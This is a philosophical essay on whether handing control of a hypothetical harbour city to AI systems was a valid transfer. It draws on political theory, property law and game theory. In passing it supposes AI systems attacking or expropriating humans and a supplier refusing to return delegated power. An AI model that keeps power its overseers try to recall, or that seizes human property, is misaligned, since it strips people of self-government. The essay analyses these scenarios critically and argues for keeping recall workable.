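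A commenter also asked Barnett whether he was proposing to capitulate in advance to whoever takes over and, if so, whether the commenter could have all of Barnett's things. The joke has a point. People who come to value their successors' welfare may be content with having lost control, but that does not make the transfer valid. Another reader noted that industrialists were not built to serve the aristocracy. If AI systems reliably worked for their owners, the owners could keep their share indefinitely, as dukes might have if every engineer had been devoted to enriching them.

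The analogy between the aristocrats and the harbour residents works well for market share but badly for self-government. In politics, the aristocrats lost power over their tenants that they arguably never had a right to, and they ended up with the same vote as their tenants. The residents lost effective control of their own affairs and are not the political equals of whatever now runs the port.

### Self-government as a right

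International law treats self-government as a right. The two human rights covenants of 1966 open with the same article, under which all peoples may freely determine their political status and pursue their own development, and this does not depend on how strong or productive they are. Britain separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritian independence, with the agreement of Mauritian ministers. In 2019, without considering how well Mauritius had done since then, the International Court of Justice advised that the separation had not been based on the free and genuine will of the people and that Britain had to end its administration of the islands.

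A harbour city is not a people in this sense, but its residents belong to one that has a right to self-determination, and the covenant on civil and political rights also gives each citizen a right to take part in public affairs. States have duties to respect both rights, so both include claims, which give the critic a firmer basis than bargaining strength. It is uncertain how much these rights protect. Courts are much better equipped to deal with a government that cancels an election than with a place that holds its elections on time but can no longer carry out the result. Critics of neocolonialism made a similar complaint about newly independent states whose economies were controlled by foreign companies, and international law gave those states little help beyond affirming their sovereignty over natural resources.

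It is more doubtful that humanity as a whole has such a right. The covenants give it to peoples, in the plural. Humanity has never governed itself as a unit, and many people have had no say in how they are governed. Their lack of a say does not rule out the right, since a colonised people can have a right to self-government before it has ever exercised it. A bigger obstacle is that nobody can exercise the right, or give it up, for all of humanity. The law of the sea shows one way round this. Its main treaty vests rights to deep-seabed minerals in mankind as a whole and sets up an authority to act on mankind's behalf. So the law can recognise humanity as a holder of rights, but states had to create that authority by treaty, and no treaty does the same for control of the future.

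For most purposes, the critic does not need to show that humanity as a whole held control. If every people lost control of its own affairs, each would have its own complaint, and together these complaints would cover nearly everyone. The critic would need a right held by the species only for influence that lies outside any people's affairs, such as a say in what happens across the Milky Way, and the case is weakest there.

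A right to govern oneself also does not include a right to govern everyone else. If newcomers with equal votes outnumber a town's old families, the families lose influence, but nothing they owned has been taken from them. Bales suggests that human disenfranchisement might be just in a mixed society if the AI systems had moral status and their greater influence came from their numbers. He adds that people deciding now whether to create such systems need not see that outcome as desirable. Nobody claims that the scheduling software in the harbour city is a citizen. If it were, the residents could claim only an equal share in running the port.

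### Whether an AI could hold it

A transfer to an AI is also valid only if the AI can hold what it receives. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the best-developed proposal for making this possible, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harms done to them, as companies already can. Their reason is human safety, and the argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious.

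They model the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Contracts let the two sides keep making small trades, worth 3 to each side, for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by a surprise attack, so peace becomes the better strategy.

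The authors ignore discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But more trades are not always enough, because if each side values the next trade at a fraction *d* of the present one, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − *d*), however long they trade. That total passes 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. Parties that trade thousands of times a day might well meet that condition, but an AI that expected its owner to replace it next month might not.

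Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs private law rights, which is conceptually very different from handing them control. With these rights, an AI system running a harbour could own a crane and sell berth schedules to the city. It would have no better claim to the council's authority than a shipping company has, and a company cannot buy a seat on the council, however much of the port it owns.

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, makes a similar proposal for different reasons. Salib and Goldstein assume that AI systems will want to keep trading for human labour, whereas Assadi thinks people could live entirely on rents and dividends and still be safe. He argues that the other 49 American states could easily win a war over Alaskans' property, worth roughly a trillion dollars, but don't vote to seize it mainly because everybody else would wonder who was next, and investment would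 collapse. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to rob humans. They could also demand wages, so companies would want to build systems that chose to pay back the cost of training them.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, objected that AI systems could adopt a rule of expropriating only those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that each generation of AI would expect newer systems to make it obsolete, and so would not want that rule. He concedes that his argument fails if one system rapidly outgrows all the others, because that system would have nobody to fear. Assadi works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, though the argument does not obviously favour its business.

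He would grant these rights only to future systems with fairly consistent goals, not to the chatbots of early 2026. Such systems could hold land and shares, and humans could own almost anything except the systems themselves. Even if all this worked, it would protect only what people own, and secure, wealthy human landlords could still have no say in how their city is run.

### Who holds title if AI systems cannot

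American law currently gives AI systems none of these rights. Salib and Goldstein describe them as the property of the companies that make them, unable to make enforceable contracts or to keep what they earn if their owners choose to take it. Several states also expressly rule out legal personhood for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists such laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and none of the statutes and bills it surveys contains an expiry date or a mechanism for scientific review. According to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, a Tennessee act excluding AI from the meaning of "person" throughout the state's code took effect in April 2026.

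Such statutes determine only what an AI can legally own, so they leave open whether it could have a moral right to property. English common law once kept married women from holding most property in their own names, yet few people now think wives were incapable of owning it. Defenders of AI ownership could argue that a system that earned its property has a moral right to it that the law fails to recognise. They would have to show that the system has the kind of interests that ownership protects, which neither Salib and Goldstein nor Assadi tries to do.

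If an AI cannot hold title to property, someone else may hold it instead. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in the 2025–26 session, would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to property. It would attribute assets that a system generates or manages to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The legislature's record shows the bill still in a House committee.

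In the harbour city those could be three different parties, such as a laboratory that trained the model, a supplier that adapted it and a port company that runs it. The bill does not rank them, though ordinary contracts would usually decide between them. The word "manages" is a bigger problem. A system that schedules berths manages the city's quays, so on a literal reading the bill could attribute the quays to the supplier. The drafters surely did not intend this, but a rule written to stop machines from acquiring property should not allow their makers to acquire it.

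Under present law, whatever the city validly transferred went to companies and their owners. Humanity as a whole lost no legal ownership, though most of the residents may have lost some to a few shareholders. Even those shareholders may not have control. Beren argues that investors already have little command over their companies' managers and would have less over AI managers that are faster and better informed, so humans could lose practical control well before they lost ownership. The port's shareholders might legally own the systems but find, as the council did, that they cannot redirect them.

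The remaining possibility is that nobody holds the authority the residents lost, because thousands of systems jointly determine what happens in the port and no person or system directs them. That would not make the authority free for the taking, like the old chair on the pavement, as a defender might claim. When a mayor resigns, the office stays vacant until the city chooses a successor, and a clerk who runs the town hall well in the meantime does not become mayor by doing so.

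## Whether delegated power can be taken back

Delegation is letting someone else use a power while keeping the right to take it back, whereas alienation is giving the power up for good, so that the recipient holds it as their own. A man who leaves his spare key with a neighbour for the summer delegates. The neighbour does nothing wrong by taking the key or letting herself in to water the plants, but she wrongs him if he asks for the key in September and she won't return it. Common-law courts treat goods similarly. Someone looking after another person's car usually becomes liable for it if they refuse, without a good reason, to return it when the owner demands it.

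The harbour city's defenders ask its critics to name the year in which somebody wronged the residents. If the council and the households only delegated their powers, the critics can concede that nobody wronged the residents in any of the ten years, and look for a wrong in what happened when the city asked for those powers back.

People who delegate power are also freer to act before any harm is done. Nozick's rule against forbidding harmless acts in advance protects what people do with their own rights, but an agent uses someone else's rights. A shopkeeper may take back the keys to the till because she is uneasy about how much her manager controls, even if he has stolen nothing. The council could have taken back the berth schedule in the second year just because the supplier was becoming too powerful, even though it could not have stopped a freight firm from buying software.

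### Mandate, trust and sale

In a mandate, an agent acts for a principal. In a trust, a trustee holds something in her own name but must use it for the beneficiaries. In a sale, the buyer can do as he likes with what he bought.

| | Who holds title | Whether the giver can recall it | What a refusal to return it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The principal | Yes, usually at any time | A wrong against the principal |
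| Trust | The trustee, for the beneficiaries | Only if the terms allow it, though a court can replace the trustee | A breach of trust, if the beneficiaries or a court had the right to call for it |
| Sale | The buyer | No | No wrong, since the buyer is keeping his own property |

A principal can generally dismiss an agent even after promising not to, although she may owe damages for breaking the promise. The main exception is a power that secures a debt. A borrower who authorises his lender to sell his ship if he fails to repay cannot withdraw that authority while he owes the money. A supplier in the harbour could rely on this exception if the council had pledged its control of the berths to secure a loan, but not merely because the supplier had spent heavily on the port.

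The council is like a trustee because it holds its powers in its own name and must use them for the residents. The supplier is more like the council's agent, and the council can end the arrangement with six months' notice. Neither relationship makes the supplier the owner of anything the residents had. The comparison with private law is loose, since residents usually cannot sue a council for breach of trust just because it governed badly, but people have long argued about political power in these terms.

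### What the Roman people gave the emperor

In the twelfth century, lawyers in Bologna began to argue about whether the Roman people had delegated their power to the emperor or given it away. They were studying the *Digest*, a collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. In it, the jurist Ulpian explains that the emperor's decisions have the force of law because the people conferred all their authority on him by a measure called the *lex regia*, or royal law. The lawyers agreed that the emperor's power had come from the people, but Ulpian had not said whether the people could take it back.

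According to Carlyle's *Political Theory of Roman Lawyers* (1909), Irnerius, Placentinus and Roger thought the people had given up their power to the emperor completely, while Azo and Hugolinus thought they could still take it back. Hugolinus called the emperor a kind of procurator, the Roman term for an agent who manages someone's affairs. The legal historian Otto von Gierke wrote in *Political Theories of the Middle Age* (1900) that, on this view, the emperor received an office and the use of power, while the substance of that power stayed with the people.

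The dispute mattered in practice because the lawyers needed to know whether a custom, which a people makes by how it behaves, could override a written law. Irnerius reasoned that the people could no longer repeal laws by custom, since they had transferred their lawmaking power to the emperor. The jurists Bulgarus and Joannes Bassianus taught that a custom observed throughout the empire could still repeal a law.

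Azo argued from precedent, writing that the people had transferred their power before and had later revoked the transfer. One of the passages he cited concerns the decemvirs, ten men whom the Romans appointed in the fifth century BC to write laws. They were supposed to serve for a year, but they extended their own term and refused to make way for successors until the army abandoned them. Azo took this as evidence that the people had kept their right. Placentinus could have replied that an army can take power back whether or not it has a right to.

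Koçak-Şimşek (2020), in *Marsilius of Padua*, says most of these jurists seem to have favoured an irrevocable transfer. Carlyle thought there was too little evidence to show which view was more common.

The two readings led to very different constitutions. Gierke points out that even the Hohenstaufen emperors, who claimed sweeping powers, could admit that their authority came from the people, because they could also say that the people had given it up permanently. An AI company could likewise admit that all its authority over a port came from the residents and still refuse to return it.

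Gierke also describes limits that both sides accepted. Writers who thought the people had only granted the use of power did not usually let the people dismiss a ruler at will. He had a right to his office as long as he kept his side of the agreement. If that were the rule in the harbour city, a majority that wanted control back would have to show that the systems had failed, which would be hard when the port is handling twice the cargo. The council's right to give notice avoids this problem because it does not depend on bad performance.

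Jurists who thought the people had given away all their power still held that a ruler needed the whole community's consent to submit to another lord or give away his lordship. This counts against the defenders of the handover, because even if the residents had given the council its powers permanently, jurists on both sides would have denied that the council alone could pass them to a supplier.

### Whether liberty can be given away for good

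Later philosophers moved from the Bologna lawyers' question of what the Romans had done to whether a people could give up all its power. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625) that it could. Jewish and Roman law allowed a man to enter another's service as a slave, so Grotius saw no reason why a whole people should not submit to a ruler and keep no power for itself. It might do so for better government or protection.

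Some writers objected that whoever appoints a ruler must remain above him. Grotius replied that people make some choices freely but cannot undo them, and gave the example of a woman who chooses her husband and must obey him afterwards. That example now weakens his argument, because lawmakers in many countries have since decided that a wife's consent at the wedding should not bind her to obey for life.

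Denmark came close to doing what Grotius described. In 1660 and 1661 its estates, which represented the nobles, clergy and townsmen, gave the king hereditary and absolute power. The King's Law of 1665 (*Lex Regia*) declared that they had done so freely. Absolute monarchy lasted until Frederick VII agreed to give it up in 1848, and Denmark adopted a constitution the next year. Because the king agreed, nobody had to settle whether the Danes had a right to demand their power back.

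Locke argued in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people cannot give a master the power of life and death over them. People cannot give away more power than they have, and he thought nobody has absolute power over their own life, because God made them and they belong to God. Locke knew that people in the Bible had sold themselves, but he argued that they sold only their labour. The master could not kill such a servant, and had to free one whose eye or tooth he knocked out.

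Locke applied the same principle to governments. He argued that the people entrust legislators with only the power to make laws, which does not include the power to appoint other legislators, so legislators cannot pass lawmaking on. In his view, the people can replace legislators who betray this trust, but they cannot take the power back while the government keeps to its terms.

A reader who rejects Locke's theology can still accept that nobody can give what they do not have, and this is a serious difficulty for anyone who claims that the harbour council gave away the power to make port rules. The defender's best answer is that AI systems only drafted the rules and the council enacted them. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), upholding a scheme in which a private company helps to run a telephone subsidy fund, partly because a public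 commission keeps the final say. The council had a real final say in the early years, when its members could read the drafts and change them, but it is doubtful that they still had one in the tenth year, when no lawyer could master the rules they were approving.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau answered Grotius in *Slavery*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). To alienate something, he said, is to give it or sell it. A man who sells himself at least gets his food, but a king gets his living from his subjects, so it is hard to see what they would gain by selling themselves. They would have to be mad to give themselves away for nothing, and madness creates no right. Rousseau also thought the agreement would be empty, because if one side owes unlimited obedience and the other owes nothing, the side that obeys has no terms it can enforce.

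Rousseau's point about the king's living is weaker against AI, since the port's systems really do support the residents. His argument about one-sided terms applies better, because residents who had given up every right against a supplier could not insist that it go on supporting them. Someone might avoid this problem by taking payment in advance, as a father might sell himself to buy his children's passage out of a famine. Rousseau would still object, because he thought giving up one's liberty meant giving up being human, and that a person without free will could not be responsible for his actions.

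John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion in *On Liberty* (1859) without relying on God or a theory of human nature. He thought others should usually let a person decide how to live, because what he chooses is evidence of what he wants, and letting him pursue it generally serves him best. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later choices, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

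Critics can point out that people often make choices they cannot undo, such as having a child. Mill accepted that life requires many limits on freedom. But a slave differs from a parent because someone else gains a right to command him, whatever he later wants. A monk who has promised lifelong obedience can still leave the monastery, and in most countries nobody will force him to return.

Nozick disagreed with Mill. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he says he believes a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. This follows from treating rights as things their holder can waive. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mack gives the example of two boxers who each agree to let the other hit them on the nose. On Nozick's view, a person could permanently waive all of his rights in this way.

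Nozick adds that a free system would let people bind themselves never to make such a sale, and that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody else may choose for them. A harbour resident could therefore sign her own affairs over to an AI company for life, but she could not sign for her neighbour. The council could not sign for the residents either unless every one of them had authorised it, which would take something like the individual sales in Demoktesis. Locke and Nozick disagree about whether the resident's own contract would bind her, but neither gives the council the power to make one for her.

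### Dependence and slavery

The technology ethicist Brian Patrick Green, in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025), applies the argument about slavery to AI. He notes that when people delegate a job to another person, somebody still knows how to do it, but if they delegate it to an AI system, that knowledge may disappear. He imagines a world in which people cannot get anything they want without a machine, and describes them as enslaved masters. Green does not think that having chosen this freely would excuse it. He argues that if we see someone trying to sell himself into slavery, we owe it to him to stop him.

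Green moves too quickly from dependence to slavery. A woman with a pacemaker may depend on it completely, but it has no right to her obedience. Green accepts that people need fire and electricity, but says that depending on another intelligence is entirely different because it would keep people in a permanent childhood. That may be a good reason to avoid such dependence, but Locke and Mill were objecting to a master's right to command. The harbour's residents may ignore any of its systems, though they lack a decent alternative.

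A handover to AI would come much closer to what Locke, Rousseau and Mill condemned if it gave the AI an enforceable and permanent right to decide. Suppose the council had signed a contract with no end date, under which the police would remove any councillor who tried to set the berth schedule by hand. All three could object to such a contract, although Locke and Rousseau were mainly concerned with unlimited power and might tolerate a permanent contract that covered only berths. None of them would have had much reason to object to the resolutions the council actually passed, because their arguments protect the right to take power back, and each resolution let the council do so.

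### When nobody wrote the terms

The council put its terms in writing, but many people who hand decisions to AI do not. A family that lets a system choose its children's school may never say whether the arrangement is for a year or indefinite. The Bologna lawyers had a worse version of this problem. Historians now doubt that a *lex regia* of the kind they were arguing about ever existed, and think later Romans invented it to explain how a republic had become a monarchy.

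Grotius holds that a people may lawfully give up its liberty, but he says he is not asking what to presume in a doubtful case. Defenders of AI control who rely on him therefore still need evidence that the people in question did give up its liberty.

When a person transfers money or shares to a stranger and gets nothing in return, English courts usually presume that the stranger is holding them for that person, unless the stranger can prove they were a gift. The courts presume this because people seldom give valuable things to strangers, and people are presumably even less likely to give a stranger control of their city.

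Who paid whom is also good evidence of whether the residents sold control or hired someone to exercise it. A buyer pays the seller for a house, whereas a landlord pays an agent to manage one. In the harbour, the council and the households paid the suppliers throughout, and no supplier ever paid them for control, which looks like hiring. The residents' higher incomes do not show that they were paid for control, because a good manager also makes his employer richer.

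People's later conduct can also help show whether they gave the power away for good. The households' contracts came up for renewal, which would make no sense if they had. A council that asks for reports and sometimes overrules the system still regards the power as its own. If it stops doing these things, it may have given the power up, or it may only have come to trust the system, as people stop checking an accountant who has never made a mistake.

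This evidence favours the residents, but they may recover less control than they want. A household that delegated control of its heating can take it back by cancelling the contract, but this will not restore its say over how the city supplies energy, which the contract never covered.

### When the means of recall decay

Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) that delegating to AI does not by itself disempower anyone. People delegate all the time and remain in charge, as long as they can still make effective decisions, replace whoever does the work and change the arrangement through their institutions. The danger is that people could lose these abilities permanently, and might then keep their formal authority but have no real influence.

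The paper uses *H* for how much influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Q* for their chance of avoiding permanent loss of that influence once a dangerous process has begun. Either can be high while the other is low. A city whose planners still make every decision has a high *H*, but if they all retire next year and nobody is training to replace them, its *Q* may be low. *H* is low in a city that automated everything last month, but *Q* is high if the old staff would come back. Sienicki and Sienicki offer *H* and *Q* as concepts and do not measure them.

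After ten years, the harbour city has a low *H*. It can still give notice, but it has no planners and few other ways to run the port. Its *Q* is harder to judge, because the council gave up after a year and, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failing to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible. The city could send twenty young people to learn berth planning at a port where humans still do it, but if every other port has automated too, there may be nobody left to teach them.

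The paper is about danger, and an arrangement can be dangerous without changing anyone's rights. A woman who lends her piano to a friend and then moves into a flat too small for it still owns the piano. Her friend may keep it for years without the loan becoming a gift, though some legal systems would eventually bar the owner's claim. Similarly, the council's resolutions did not become permanent when its last planner retired.

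But this helps the residents less than they might hope. A refusal to return the power would wrong them, but nobody refused when the council gave notice. The supplier may have been willing to leave. If so, it did not wrong the city by staying, and the critics still have to show who failed in a duty to keep the city's powers usable.

When delegated power is hard to take back, the agent is sometimes responsible. Agents generally have to keep proper records for their principals and put their principals' interests first. A supplier that stored the port's records in a form only its own system could read, or hired away the last planner so that the council could not replace it, would in effect have refused in advance to return the power. Sometimes the council is at fault for letting its staff go. Part of the problem may be nobody's fault, since the automated traffic would move up the coast whoever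 ran the port, and recovering the berth schedule would not stop it.

Someone could object that a grant of power nobody can revoke is permanent in practice. Locke would have had some sympathy with this objection. He wrote that it is no use telling people they may set up a new legislature once they have lost the old one, because by then it is too late. He compared this to telling them to become slaves first and look after their liberty afterwards. He concluded that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it.

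On that reasoning, a right to recall a power should include a right to keep the recall workable. The harbour council might have had to employ a few more planners than it needed and run the port by hand for one week a year. These precautions would have cost money, and a rival port that skipped them could have charged less. If the residents had a right to these precautions, the council wronged the residents when it dropped them, well before the referendum.

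The remaining question is on what terms the supplier holds its power once the city cannot take it back. The law on powers of attorney is a useful comparison. At common law, an agent's authority generally ended when the person who appointed him lost the mental capacity to supervise him, which was often when she needed him most. Parliament therefore created powers of attorney for England and Wales that continue after that point. She still owns her house, even though she can no longer dismiss her attorney. He has to act in her best interests and consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and a court can remove him if he abuses his position. If the supplier is in a similar position, it may keep running the port for now, but it should be helping the city train new planners.

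## Whether choices made under competitive pressure are voluntary

The freight firms in the harbour city read their contracts before they signed, and nobody threatened them. But by the fourth year, firms that kept their human dispatchers were going out of business. If a firm under that pressure automated voluntarily, its contract is like any other sale under the entitlement theory. If competition forced it to sign, the contract may not have transferred everything that a free choice would have, even though nobody cheated. Philosophers disagree about such cases because some judge voluntariness by whether the people who narrowed the options had a right to do so, and others by how bad the remaining options were.

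### Twenty-six couples

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that a worker who must take a job or starve can still take it voluntarily, though many readers doubt this. For Nozick, it depends on what limited the worker's alternatives. Facts of nature do not make a choice non-voluntary. He would rather fly unaided to some places, but he still walks to them voluntarily. When other people have limited the alternatives, the choice is non-voluntary only if they had no right to act as they did.

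Nozick's example has 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry. Everyone agrees on how desirable each person is, so he can rank one sex from A to Z and the other from A′ to Z′. A and A′ are each other's first choice, and they marry. B would have preferred A′, and B′ would have preferred A, but both are taken, so B and B′ marry each other. Each couple has fewer options than the one before, until Z and Z′ can only marry each other or stay single, though each would prefer any of the 25 people already married. Nozick holds that they still marry voluntarily, because everyone who turned them down had a right to.

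Nozick treats the labour market in the same way. His worker, also called Z, must work or starve because other people's choices have left him no better option. Nozick holds that Z still takes the job voluntarily if everyone from A to Y acted voluntarily and within their rights. To check whether they did, he starts with A, whose choices helped to set the options for everyone after her, and works down the alphabet.

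The last freight firm to automate is in the same position as Z in Nozick's example. Its rivals had the right to buy software and cut their prices, and its customers had the right to leave. By Nozick's test, the firm automated voluntarily because those who limited its options acted within their rights, even if the alternative was bankruptcy.

The marriage example is persuasive partly because almost everyone thinks people may refuse to marry for any reason or none. Z therefore has no complaint against those who turned him down, but he could still have had very little choice.

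### A rightful fence

G. A. Cohen separated those two ideas in his 1977 essay *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*. He gave the example of a villager who has a right of way across a farmer's land until the farmer wrongfully fences it off. Nozick would agree that the farmer has forced the villager to take another route. A second villager regularly crosses a different farm, but only because its owner tolerates it. The owner then puts up a fence, for a good reason and within his rights. On Nozick's test, nobody has forced the second villager to change his route, although his way is blocked too. Cohen thought it obvious that both villagers had been forced.

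Cohen later pointed out that if rightful acts could not force anyone to do anything, a justly convicted criminal would not be forced to stay in prison. In his view, a person is forced to do something when he has no reasonable or acceptable alternative, whether or not anybody has wronged him.

A defender could reply that Nozick needed a test for which choices transfer title, not an account of the everyday meaning of "forced". Such a test may sensibly ignore pressure that nobody was wrong to apply. But this reply makes the entitlement theory less attractive. People are drawn to the idea that voluntary exchanges preserve justice because they imagine exchanges that both sides freely wanted. If "voluntary" means only that nobody violated anyone's rights, a reader who sympathises with the worker has much less reason to accept that idea.

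In *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998), the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that libertarian defences of an unregulated market depend on a "moralised" definition of voluntariness, meaning one that already contains a judgement about rights. Such a definition also risks circularity. A transfer gives the recipient a right only if it was voluntary, and it was voluntary only if other people acted within their rights, which depend on earlier transfers. This is harmless if everyone agrees who owned what at the start, because one can then work forwards, as with Ana's boat, but it is a serious problem when people disagree about the starting rights. If the harbour's residents claim a right to keep their port under human control, the defender cannot refute them by saying that the freight firms acted within their rights, because that is what the residents dispute.

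### No acceptable alternative

In *The free market, force and choice*, Olsaretti (2004) argues that libertarians have confused freedom with voluntariness. Having options makes people free, but it does not ensure that they choose voluntarily. On her test, a choice is non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because they believe their alternatives are unacceptable.

Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, uses two of Olsaretti's examples to explain the distinction between being free and acting voluntarily. Daisy lives in a desert city that she wants to leave. Nobody would stop her, but she stays because the journey would kill her. She is free to leave but stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives happily in a city surrounded by an impenetrable fence. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she would stay anyway. A harbour resident who loves the automated port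 is like Wendy, even if the resident could not get away from its systems. A family that hates automated lending but cannot get credit any other way is more like Daisy.

The standard for an acceptable alternative is objective, so a man who thinks only champagne is fit to drink is not forced to drink it at a party. Bornschein (2022) reports in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* that Olsaretti has no complete account of what makes an alternative unacceptable, but that she includes having to go without food, water or shelter.

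Whether a choice is voluntary also depends on what the chooser believes about her options. In one of Colburn's cases, a robber points a gun at a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe because she thinks he will shoot her. The gun is empty, so Hilda has an acceptable alternative, but she does not know it and therefore acts non-voluntarily. The robber then tries another manager, Grace, who has heard about the empty gun and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. This time the gun is loaded. Grace has no acceptable alternative, but she acts voluntarily because her lack of alternatives is not why she opens the safe.

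Oddly, this means that if a software salesman persuades a freight firm's owner that keeping human dispatchers will ruin him by spring, the owner may automate non-voluntarily even if his firm would have survived with them. A better-informed owner in the same market would have chosen voluntarily.

Colburn wants to limit the test to serious harm to the chooser, or to people whose well-being she treats as her own. Otherwise, someone who jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby because walking past would be wrong would be acting non-voluntarily and would deserve no praise. An alternative also has to be bad in itself, so a very profitable offer does not force anyone to accept it merely because refusing would be irrational.

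Colburn's hardest case is Carlos, who takes a farm job that exposes him to dangerous pesticides because he would otherwise starve. Carlos takes it non-voluntarily. But suppose he could also earn a decent living by growing coca for drug traffickers, and refuses because he thinks it wrong. Colburn says that Carlos then takes the farm job voluntarily, though he may still deserve help for other reasons. Olsaretti replies in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, accepting what Colburn says about beliefs but arguing that the moral character of options should affect voluntariness too.

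### A hundred freight firms

A game with 100 identical freight firms shows how far Nozick's test and Olsaretti's can diverge. The numbers below are one firm's yearly profit.

| | If all the other firms keep human control | If all the other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps human control | 10 | 3 |
| It automates | 12 | 8 |

In this hundred-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, a firm earns more by automating whether the others keep human control (12 rather than 10) or automate (8 rather than 3). Every firm therefore automates and earns 8, although every firm would have preferred the 10 it could have earned if all had kept human control.

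Suppose that profits fall linearly as rivals automate. When *k* of the other 99 firms have automated, a firm that keeps human control earns 10 − 7*k*/99 and a firm that automates earns 12 − 4*k*/99. The advantage of automating is the difference, 2 + 3*k*/99, which grows from 2 for the first firm to 5 for the last, so the firms that hold out longest face the strongest pressure to automate.

The first firm to automate gains 2. Each of its 99 rivals loses only about 0.07, but together they lose 7. Like the Gloucester schoolmasters, the rivals could not sue over their losses, and few would notice them. Once more than 50 firms have automated, even those firms earn less than the 10 that every firm earned at the start.

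On Nozick's test, all 100 firms chose voluntarily. No firm could have kept its 10 without the cooperation of the others, who had a right not to cooperate, just as A′ had a right not to marry B. In the marriage example, though, A and A′ got their first choice, so any arrangement that helped Z would have left somebody else worse off. In the freight game, once every firm has automated, all of them would gain by going back together. Nozick would still call the firms' choices voluntary, because he thinks people may refuse to cooperate even when cooperating would benefit them. But his verdict is harder to accept here, since nobody would lose if a rule kept all the firms at 10.

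Nozick's procedure also requires a first firm whose choice doesn't depend on the others'. The harbour city had one, which automated when nobody was pressing it. In many industries, though, each firm automates because it expects the others to. Whether each firm's choice is voluntary then depends on whether its rivals' choices are, so it is equally consistent to say that all the firms chose voluntarily or that none did. Nozick could avoid this circularity by asking only whether each firm acted within its rights, but his verdict would then depend entirely on what those rights are.

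Olsaretti's test requires a judgement about what profit is too low to be acceptable. Suppose the owners need 5 to live decently and the firms automate one at a time. A firm can still earn 5 with human dispatchers until 71 of its rivals have automated. The first 71 firms to automate therefore had an acceptable alternative and chose voluntarily. The last 29 had no acceptable alternative, and their choices were not voluntary if that was why they automated. Under her test, two firms can sign identical contracts with the same supplier, one voluntarily and the other not.

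The number of firms that acted non-voluntarily depends heavily on how much their owners need to live on. If they need 4, only the last 15 firms did, and if they need 6, the last 43 did. This illustrates an objection that the economist Anthony de Jasay made in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*. Options are more or less acceptable, but Olsaretti needs them to be either acceptable or not because she wants to sort exchanges into just and unjust ones. Jasay is right that any exact line will be partly arbitrary. But laws regularly draw such lines, such as the voting age, and an owner who loses his home is well below any plausible line for an acceptable outcome.

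A standard of well-being is harder to apply to a company, which has no well-being of its own. An owner-driver who would lose his house if he kept human control has no acceptable alternative to giving it up. A pension fund that owns 1 per cent of a freight firm would lose little if the firm closed, and the managers who chose the software might find other jobs within a month. In a large firm, the people who made the decision may have had acceptable alternatives while the drivers they employed had none.

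A far-sighted owner may automate in the first year because she expects to be earning 3 by the fourth. Colburn discusses an alcoholic who gives up drinking because it will eventually kill him. One more drink probably would not, so Colburn says he stops voluntarily. In his view, a long-term choice is non-voluntary only if the part the person must carry out now is non-voluntary. By this reasoning, the owner automated voluntarily, because her firm could have survived another month with human dispatchers. Gradual pressure would then rarely count as forcing anyone until it was nearly too late. This seems too strict. A family that leaves a village because the sea will take it in ten years had no acceptable way to stay, even though they could have stayed another month.

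### The locked room

Each member of a group may be free to do something that they cannot all do. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), Cohen imagines ten people in a locked room with a single heavy key. Any of them could pick it up, open the door and leave, but the door would then close for good on the other nine. Nobody tries to leave. Each of the ten is free to leave because nobody would stop them, but only as long as no one else leaves. Cohen says that they are individually free but collectively unfree, since only one of them can get out.

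He was thinking of workers who could escape wage labour by opening a small shop. Some did, including many immigrants to Britain, so not every worker had to sell his labour. But there was room for only so many shops, so workers as a class could not escape.

The harbour city might have room for one firm with human dispatchers, serving customers who ship antiques and will pay extra. Any of the 100 firms could have taken that place in the market, but as in Cohen's example, only one of them could take it. So a defender of the handover can't cite this firm as proof that all the others could have done the same.

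Somebody might object that a group's unfreedom matters only if it makes some individual unfree, and nobody in Cohen's room is prevented from doing anything he tries to do. Philosophical republicans, who think a person is unfree when others have unchecked power over him, can answer that each prisoner's way out depends on nine others who could close it at any moment.

In Cohen's room, any single prisoner can leave, but all ten cannot. The freight game has the opposite structure. A single firm cannot keep human control without losing most of its profit, but all 100 firms could if they acted together. They have no way to commit themselves to doing so.

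Nozick recognized that people can reasonably refuse to do something alone that they would gladly do if others joined them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he discusses people who support a compulsory scheme to relieve poverty but would stop giving if it became voluntary. He suggests that a gift may cost the giver more or achieve less when others don't give. He also notes that some evils make one another worse, so treating one case does little unless others treat the rest at the same time. Both reasons apply to the freight firms. A firm that holds out alone loses 5, and its dispatchers alone cannot sustain a trade that needs training colleges and a labour market.

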